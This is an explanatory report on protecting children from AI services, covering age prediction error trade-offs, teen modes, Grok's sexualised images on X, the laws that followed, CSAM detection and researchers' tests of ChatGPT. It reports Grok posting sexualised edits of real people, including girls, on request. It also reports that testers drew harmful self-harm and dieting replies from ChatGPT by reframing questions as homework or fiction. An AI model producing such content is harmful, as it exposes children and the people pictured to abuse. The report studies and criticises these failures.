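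Accuracy also varies with the photograph and the person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's report on these tests, found that one algorithm misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by 2.8 years on average in police mugshots, but by 10.5 years in visa photographs. Sex and region of birth also affected accuracy. The tests did not cover disguises or other deception. In the Australian trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme observed more wrongly accepted users among people with darker skin, so the same check would give children with darker skin less protection.

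### A worked example of age prediction

Age prediction estimates a user's age from data the company already has, so the user doesn't have to submit a selfie. A model gives each account a score, such as a 70% chance that the user is under 18, and the company decides what score is high enough to treat the user as a child.

Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 users who are minors, and the service uses a model to predict which users are minors. The model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, so it flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults and misses 10,000 minors. A third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of adults, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

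The company can change the balance by moving the threshold. The error rates below are invented, but any model of this kind has the same trade-off.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 75% | 25,000 | 9,000 (1%) | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 10,000 | 45,000 (5%) | 33% |
| Flag doubtful cases too | 97% | 3,000 | 180,000 (20%) | 65% |

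Moving from the middle threshold to the strictest one protects another 7,000 minors and restricts another 135,000 adults, or about 19 adults for each extra minor. That ratio may be acceptable if a flagged adult loses only romantic role-play and can get it back with a selfie, but probably not if flagged users lose the whole service.

The share of users who are minors also matters. On a companion app where 30% of users are minors, the middle threshold would flag 270,000 minors and only 35,000 adults. An app popular with teenagers can therefore justify a stricter threshold than a chatbot that mostly serves office workers.

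### What OpenAI does with the answer

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. Its model considers how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The model could presumably misclassify a maths teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon as a child.

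Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a separate version of the chatbot, ChatGPT for Teens, if the model estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. This version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). California's Adam's Law will require similar limits. ChatGPT for Teens also steers pupils away from copying homework answers and suggests a break to teenagers who have been active for 90 minutes within three hours, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), a digest of press reports.

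Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but they cannot read the child's conversations. They can also receive an alert if the child appears to be in serious danger, and a trained person reviews each alert before OpenAI sends it. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a US group that campaigns on children's online safety, objects that most parents never use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. The automatic protections therefore matter more than the optional ones, and they depend on OpenAI predicting the user's age correctly.

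OpenAI describes the inputs to its age-prediction model in some detail but gives no error rate. The only public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats this figure, along with an estimate of 100 million underage users a week. If the rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would treat 12 million minors as adults. The model may have improved since, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models reply to under-18s on subjects such as self-harm, and it could publish the age predictor's error rates in the same documents.

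Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wants evidence that the protections work before parents rely on them, Slashdot reports. He also warns that teenagers who once lied about their age may still be using the adult version. The model estimates only whether a user is under 18, so a correctly flagged ten-year-old may end up in a version designed for teenagers, even though the service officially excludes children that young.

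Ofcom is sceptical about inference in general. In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (July 2026), it expressed "serious doubts" about the methods some popular social media services use and announced an investigation of TikTok. According to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026), Ofcom wants companies to replace or supplement inference unless they can prove it is highly effective.

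Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports a concern that age inference probably cannot support a ban at the point of entry, because a new account has no history to analyse. OpenAI applies the safer version of its service when it has too little information about a user. That is sensible for a chatbot that teenagers may use anyway, but it would not help a service that must keep them out altogether.

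### Character.AI, Meta and Google

Character.AI went further than OpenAI, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. To find minors who had claimed to be adults, the company combined its own prediction model with outside checks.

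Closing the chat to children removed the risk that a character would flirt with a user known to be 14, or encourage her to depend on it. It also made mistakes about age more serious. A child mistaken for an adult still has full access to adult companions, and an adult mistaken for a child loses the main reason for using the app. Teenagers also have more reason to lie about their age, because they lose access to the characters they talk to if they give their real birth date.

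Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The suspension covered users who had given a teenage birth date and those Meta suspected were teenagers, based on its own detection systems. Both groups could still use Meta's general assistant. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

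In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of US account holders from signals such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watch. Adults whom it mistakes for minors can correct the error with an identity document or a selfie. Gemini applies stricter content rules to teenagers, and parents can let children under 13 use it through a supervised account. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published an error rate for its age prediction. Only tests with teenage accounts can show whether the companies' settings for teenagers prevent harmful replies.

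### Privacy and leaked documents

An adult may have good reasons not to identify herself to a chatbot. She might want to ask about an abusive husband or a sexually transmitted infection, and not trust a company to keep her passport separate from her questions. Privacy is also an issue in the American dispute over whether the Constitution allows states to require age checks.

The strongest evidence for this concern is a breach at Discord, a messaging service. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor may have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages. Appeals are the standard remedy for adults wrongly flagged as children, but here they created the collection of documents that the hackers reached.

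Deleting age-check data quickly would reduce that risk considerably. OpenAI says that Persona, which checks ages for it, deletes a user's selfie or document within seven days. By contrast, Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that some providers in the Australian trial were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The trial's organisers also warned that their review of privacy and security was not deep enough to clear any of the 48 participating companies (Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part A*).

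A better solution is a token that proves age and nothing else. A bank or checking company confirms once that a woman is over 18 and gives her phone a digitally signed statement saying so. She can then show the statement to a chatbot company without revealing her name or date of birth. In a well-designed system, the bank doesn't learn which chatbot she used. Yoti points out that a token is only as reliable as the check behind it, so one based on a typed birth date is worthless. An adult can also lend a child a phone that holds a valid token.

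OpenAI's system reveals more than a token would, because Persona can pass OpenAI the user's date of birth when a yes or no would be enough to remove the teenage protections. Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, since it analyses what people discuss and when. OpenAI stops running it on accounts that have verified their age, so a user who dislikes the analysis can usually end it only by giving Persona a selfie or a document.

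### Adults in teen mode, and teenagers elsewhere

Soon after OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide, adults complained that it had put them in teen mode and that they would have to give up privacy to get out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI says they can verify their age or keep the teenage protections. This choice is a minor inconvenience for someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets, but it is more serious for a novelist writing a violent scene or an adult recovering from an assault, who may need a frank conversation that the teenage version handles with extra caution.

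OpenAI does not show ads in accounts it treats as belonging to under-18s, so it loses some advertising revenue whenever it flags a user as a minor, whether or not it is right. This gives it a commercial reason to prefer a threshold that flags fewer users, and gives regulators a reason to ask how often it misclassifies both adults and minors.

Age checks may also push teenagers towards services that have none. Most of the evidence so far comes from pornography sites. Between July and December 2025, 32 services in the UK completed more than 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. Ofcom found that circumvention appeared low, though children may not admit to it in surveys. It also found that 8% of children tried to reach pornography, and that half of these children reached only sites with age checks. The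 checks therefore seem to block or deter many children, but others still find sites that ignore the law, often through a search engine.

Those results may not carry over to chatbots, because Ofcom's sample consisted of pornography, dating and social media services (Miah and Littlewood, 2026, in *Online Safety*). A teenager who meets an age check on a pornography site may give up, but one who has lost a character she confided in for a year has a stronger motive to look for a replacement. Judging by the answers that four companion companies gave Australia's regulator, she could have found one easily. Nobody appears to have measured how many of Character.AI's young users moved to other apps.

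Regulators can reduce this problem by enforcing the same rules against small apps and asking app stores to act on age signals. Some protections work without any age check. If a chatbot applies a good crisis protocol to every user, the protocol will cover the 10,000 minors whom the predictor in the example missed, and adults won't have to prove their age to get the same help.

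## Sexual images made with AI

Age checks can keep children away from adult chatbots, but they don't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads to one. Laws on sexual images therefore protect the child in the picture, regardless of who made it. In January 2026, sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how poorly those laws fitted a tool that could alter anyone's photograph on request. Most of the images appeared on the social network X, which xAI also owns.

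### What Grok allowed

X users can give Grok instructions by tagging its account in a reply to any post. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs this way, according to Newswav. A man could reply to a stranger's selfie with an instruction to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. About 95% were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post, and at least a quarter of the requests were for images. Some teenagers had posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Male users then asked for the same girl in "a tiny black bikini", or for something much worse, and Grok complied.

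Use of the feature rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

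X responded by limiting image generation on its platform to paying users, and then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Holyrood dates these steps to 9 and 14 January. In *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of the images it sampled in December, but in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. However, Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private, Conger and colleagues found.

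### How many of the images showed children?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts imply about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

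A random sample is a sound method, but 101 is a small number to scale up, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition matters more than this sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real people, or whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it.

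The estimate is also not a count of illegal images. Newswav reports that CCDH's researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Vergnolle's statement that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images is stronger than the study's finding.

Bouchaud's sample offers a rough check. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of 20,000 Grok images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such pictures. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because Bouchaud's ended on 1 January, just as the surge began. But even the lower figure would still mean thousands of sexualised pictures of children in under two weeks.

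Some of Grok's output was probably criminal by any standard. In January the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, reported criminal pictures of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. On X, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. Engadget adds that anyone with the direct address could still open images from deleted posts.

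### Ofcom and the two Groks

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The case concerned X's duties under the Online Safety Act on illegal content and on children. Ofcom researchers also used their own test accounts to audit X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found a fault in X's age checks that let unverified accounts see pornography in some circumstances. X fixed the fault at once. Ofcom then stopped assessing whether X had met its children's safety duties, and made no findings on them.

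The children's duties concern what young users of X might see. Ofcom has given up, at least for now, on ruling whether X ever properly considered what Grok might show to children. But the case still covers whether X did enough to stop Grok's pictures of children from spreading, because CSAM is illegal content. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026.

The investigation covers X but not the making of illegal images in Grok's own app. If a man asks Grok on X to undress a 15-year-old in a photo and Grok posts the picture as a reply, other users can see it, so X's illegal content duties apply. If he makes the same picture in the Grok app and saves it to his phone, he commits a crime, but xAI has no such duties because no other user has encountered the picture and no search was involved. If he later posts it on X, X has duties for that copy, but xAI still has none for making it.

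Pornography rules apply to the app, but they only require age checks. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI under these rules. That would have been poorly suited to the problem, because an adult who passed an age check could still use the app to make images that undress children. Ministers could close the gap using section 216A, the power over AI services they took in April.

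### The other investigations

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has a wider reach here than Ofcom. On 3 February it opened an investigation into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful altered images. A photograph of an identifiable girl is personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version, so the ICO can examine the standalone app. It has less legal basis to act when a model generates an image of a child who does not exist. The investigation of xAI was still open in October.

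The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her analysis. She found that none of the three annual reports X had filed on the risks of its service mentioned Grok. In her view, X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a "related system".

In its reports, X had also rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" and treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and platform access. That approach overlooks children who have no account but appear in pictures on X. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's reading, other platforms will find it much harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their risk reports.

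In the United States, state governments acted first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded that it stop creating and distributing the images. Later that month, 35 attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. California was in a fairly strong position because its criminal law has expressly covered AI-made CSAM since January 2025. Campaigners also asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. Engadget reported that neither had done so when CCDH published its study, although both had removed similar apps from smaller developers.

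### What the law now prohibits

Lawmakers can act against the person who makes an image, the company that supplies the tool, or the platform that carries the image. The UK now acts against all three, while US federal law and the EU's new ban each leave out at least one.

| | Making the image | Supplying the tool | Carrying the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A crime, for images of children and of non-consenting adults | A crime if the tool is for that purpose | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
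| US federal law | A crime for most realistic images of children; no general offence for adults | No specific offence | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| EU AI Act | Banned for organisations that use AI for this purpose | Banned, including for tools with inadequate safeguards | Left to other laws |

In the UK, two sections of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 cover tools for making sexual images. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, as Winston Taylor explains. The maximum sentence is five years. A typical case would be an ordinary image model retrained on abuse pictures. Section 99 covers nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It bans making, adapting, supplying or offering these tools, but not possessing them.

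A boy who downloads a nudification app commits no offence under section 99, but he commits a crime if he uses it on a classmate's photograph, because making a sexual image of anyone under 18 is already illegal, even if the image is fake. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. Prosecution is a sensible threat against a stranger but may be a poor way to deal with a 13-year-old who has done something cruel and stupid.

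Neither section fits well when users misuse a general image generator. xAI could argue that it built Grok to make pictures of all kinds, and prosecutors would have to show that the tool was for abuse images or fake nudes. The EU wrote its ban with this problem in mind.

### The 48-hour rules

Section 100 of the UK Act requires social networks and search services to deal with a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours. Social networks must also remove identical copies. Even if a girl reports a fake nude of herself as soon as it is posted, most of her year group could see it before the 48-hour deadline.

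The word "identical" is also a weakness for AI-generated images, because a classmate who still has the original photograph can generate a slightly different fake in seconds, and the girl may have to report that one too.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces these platform requirements.

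The Act applies to platforms that mainly carry what users post. It does not criminalize creating a fake, and a nudification site that sends each picture privately to the customer has nothing to take down. The Act's definition of an intimate image also excludes most bikini pictures, so much of what Grok posted would not have qualified.

Other federal laws cover images of children more fully. They treat a computer-made picture as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real child, or if somebody made it by altering a photograph of an identifiable child. Images of wholly invented children are the difficult case. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography that involved no real child, and Congress replaced it with a law limited largely to obscene images. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that a man could not be prosecuted for merely possessing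 obscene AI-made images at home. The government appealed, and making or distributing such images remains a crime.

### The EU ban

The EU's ban on AI systems that make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, as part of the AI Act. It covers both purpose-built tools and, according to the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), general systems for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. Providers must also correct reported misuse.

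Grok would probably have failed this test in early January, since anyone could get the result by typing a short reply. But the ban on images of adults covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither. The rule on children relies on an older EU definition of abuse material that centres on sexual conduct and sexual organs, so it may also exclude many of the swimwear pictures in CCDH's count.

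The test for users is narrower. A company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act does not treat private individuals as "deployers", so a schoolboy who makes such images at home is a matter for national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is still consulting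 on guidelines for the ban, until 8 January 2027.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned, described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which appeared to have gone, was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. That may achieve more than fines, because a site that loses its adverts and its place in the app stores loses most of its customers.

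One day is too soon to call the ban a failure. Vergnolle raises a more serious objection when she asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. Her objection holds for Grok on X, which the Digital Services Act already covered, but it is weaker for small nudification sites, because that law imposes few duties on a site that makes a picture for one customer and shows it to nobody else.

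### Finding images nobody has seen before

Platforms have used hash matching for years to find CSAM. Software turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as illegal. The better kinds of hash hardly change if somebody resizes or crops the image. The method makes few mistakes, and nobody at the platform has to look at the image first.

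Hash matching compares an image's code with a list of codes for known abuse images, and a newly generated picture has no code on that list. An offender could make a thousand variations of one image, and finding the first would not lead an analyst to the others. Hash matching is still useful against AI images that circulate widely, once somebody has identified them. It can also stop a user from uploading a known abuse picture for a chatbot to alter.

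To find new images, companies use classifiers, which are models trained on examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. OpenAI released one on 16 November 2026, free to approved organisations. It also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This could be important to police, who need to know whether there is a real child to rescue, but an error could lead an officer to give a real child's case low priority.

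OpenAI estimates that the new classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200. Reviewers would see 320 innocent images instead of 800, but most flags would still be wrong. On a service with more abuse, a larger share of the flags would be correct. At fal, a company that hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

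Classifiers can flag innocent images, such as a parent's picture of a toddler in the bath. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who lost his Google account and came under police investigation after he photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Classifiers can also miss images of a 16-year-old who looks 20, just as face checks can let her into adult services. Human review is therefore essential, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must have a way to review and report flagged images before they can use OpenAI's tool.

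Ofcom finished its own rules on detection on the same day. Large platforms will have to look for previously unseen CSAM, but only in what users share publicly (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026). Platforms that host users' content must also permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM, with some exceptions. Pornography sites will have to use hash matching (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. Ofcom already expected platforms to use hash matching against intimate images of adults, including AI fakes, by 30 September 2026 (Ofcom, 2026).

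These rules concern images that people share, so they would not require xAI to scan what its app produces in private. This is unfortunate, because a company that runs an image generator has better opportunities to stop such images than a social network does. It can refuse the request, check the photograph the user uploads, and run a classifier on the result before anybody sees it. No company can apply these measures when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

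### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of them in the most severe category under UK law. Trained analysts confirm each item, so the figure is a reliable minimum. But it depends on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and it excludes material that offenders keep private. The rise partly reflects improvements in video models during the year.

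The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from American technology companies, has counted far more. It received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024, 485,000 in the first half of 2025 and more than a million in all of 2025. The great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it was collecting to train AI models and found what appeared to be copies of existing abuse images, so most of that year's reports were not about images made with AI.

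Other reports involve a user who typed a request that the model refused, or who uploaded an old image to a chatbot. A company that starts searching more thoroughly will report more, even if its users behave no worse. Neither organisation's figures show how many AI images exist or how many children they depict, and adding the two sets of figures together would be meaningless.

### Can a company legally test its own model?

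Asking an image generator for CSAM, the obvious way to test whether it will produce any, could make the tester a criminal in the UK. It is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic fake, and generating one on a computer counts as making it. A tester therefore breaks the law only if the model produces such an image, which is also how the test reveals a dangerous flaw. Section 72 could cause further difficulty for anyone who keeps a copy of an offender's model to study it, although it has some exceptions and defences.

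Developers have worked around this by testing indirectly. They can check whether a model refuses a request before it generates an image, or test separately whether it can produce adult nudity and realistic children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. These tests are useful, but they don't show whether a particular safeguard holds when somebody tries hard to get past it.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce sexual images of children. It added the measure to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. Authorised testers must follow conditions meant to keep the images secure and protect the staff who see them. Anyone without authorisation still risks prosecution, so an independent researcher who wants to check a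 company's claims will need the government's permission or an approved partner.

American testers have less protection. Federal law offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but this is too narrow to protect a testing programme that might run thousands of prompts. The EU's ban allows people to handle such material if they have a lawful reason, but each country's law determines whether a tester has one.

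The British power also permits testing without requiring it. When the government announced the plan, the NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory for developers. It has a good case for compulsory testing of image generators that anyone can use, because the companies least likely to volunteer are probably those whose models most need testing.

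## Testing whether a chatbot is safe for children

Charities, universities and regulators have all tested chatbots' written replies, which carries much less legal risk than asking an image generator for abuse pictures. They usually pose as a child, send a set of messages and count the harmful replies. This is a good way to find failures, but proving that a chatbot is safe is much harder.

### Why takedown figures are not enough

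Ofcom says X's duties include making harmful content easy to report and acting on complaints. A regulator can check whether X acts on complaints by counting the reported posts that are still online. That count is of little use for a chatbot, because removing one harmful reply doesn't stop the chatbot from writing another for the next child who asks.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that counted Grok's sexualised images, tested OpenAI's complaints procedure. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT replies through a form for EU users. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. That is a poor record, but even prompt answers to all 20 would not have shown how ChatGPT would reply to other children.

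A better measure is how often the chatbot fails under stated conditions, such as the product version, the user's age, the questions, the length of the conversation and the definition of harm. The failure rate can vary greatly with these conditions. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 40% of questions about methods of self-harm, and one teenage conversation in 1,000 contains such a question. A campaign group could correctly report that the chatbot fails on 40% of these questions, and the company could correctly report that it fails in 0.04% of teenage conversations. In ten million such conversations, either rate would amount to 4,000 harmful replies.

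### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

For its report *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations of up to two hours, using 20 prompts for each child. It also sent the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful.

After OpenAI released GPT-5, CCDH compared it with its predecessor on questions about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. According to CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), 53% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 43% of the older model's. OpenAI has since replaced both models. A newer model is not necessarily safer, so a company cannot rely on a test of the previous one.

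CCDH, which changed the last word of its name from "Hate" to "Harm" in 2026, tested ChatGPT again that October. It published the results on 23 November in a report, *Safety Not Found*, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the method in the most detail. Researchers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each of four free accounts, registered to 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and started a new conversation for each question.

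The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first replies (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 tests, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, and obtained a harmful reply in 49 of those. In total, 98 of the 120 tests (82%) produced a harmful reply. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers do not apply this method consistently across AI products.

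CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it enabled or encouraged dangerous behaviour, or made it seem normal, even if the reply also contained a warning. In one test, ChatGPT said it could not create menus with very low calorie limits, then gave an example of a zero-calorie day, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). CCDH was right to count that as a failure, because a child can skip the warning and follow the plan. But CCDH's own staff graded the replies. The 120 tests also used only 30 different questions, so another set could have given a quite different rate of harmful replies.

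### Two of four parents received no alert

*Safety Not Found* is also the source of a widely repeated finding about ChatGPT's parental alerts. CCDH linked each of the four accounts to a parent account and waited at least a day before testing. The UK and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received another, Brinsa reports. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests ended.

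This proves that the alerts can fail, but four accounts are too few to estimate how often. With two failures in four accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 93%. An outsider also cannot tell whether OpenAI's software missed the messages or a human reviewer dismissed them.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had found worse results a few weeks earlier. Its testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and played children in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. None of the parents received an alert, according to the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The company told the Institute that alerts start working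 only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts.

Some of the Institute's accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so OpenAI's explanation may account for part of the result. It cannot explain the results from the American and Canadian accounts in CCDH's test, which had been linked for at least a day. The Institute theorizes that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, because it received alerts only on accounts with such a history, but the quick alerts in the UK and Ireland count against this. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert and how many serious cases its system misses.

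### A test designed by psychiatrists

The Institute's main test gives the best evidence on how ChatGPT replies to teenagers in distress. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts mostly registered to users aged 13 to 17, about half before and half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. They asked 390 different questions about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 questions on 13-year-olds' accounts.

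| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A crisis hotline, on suicide and self-harm questions only | 88% | 77% |

The teenage version therefore offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists wanted one. It also asked questions far less often, although a clinician would want to know, for example, whether a child who mentions pills has already taken any. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

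The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to give a girl a minimum calorie count for restricting her diet, treated fainting as a sign of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. It also refused every romantic or sexual role-play request in the tests, but it answered in character when testers wrote as jealous partners without mentioning romance.

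It's difficult to tell how much of the change came from the teenage version, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. The Institute also did not calculate how closely its graders agreed. OpenAI has released newer models since September, so the percentages may no longer describe what a teenager would see.

### Benchmarks for minors

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare many models easily. Three recent examples are *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025); KIDBench, introduced in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026); and the benchmark in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026).

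| Benchmark | Ages | Prompts | Who grades | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Afroogh | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 written to provoke harmful replies | People | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others, in 2025 versions that their makers have since replaced |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 single questions and 100 simulated conversations | Another AI model | 13, including small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
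| *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* | Chinese adolescents | 715 single questions and 100 conversations of four turns | Automatic judge | 13 that anyone can download |

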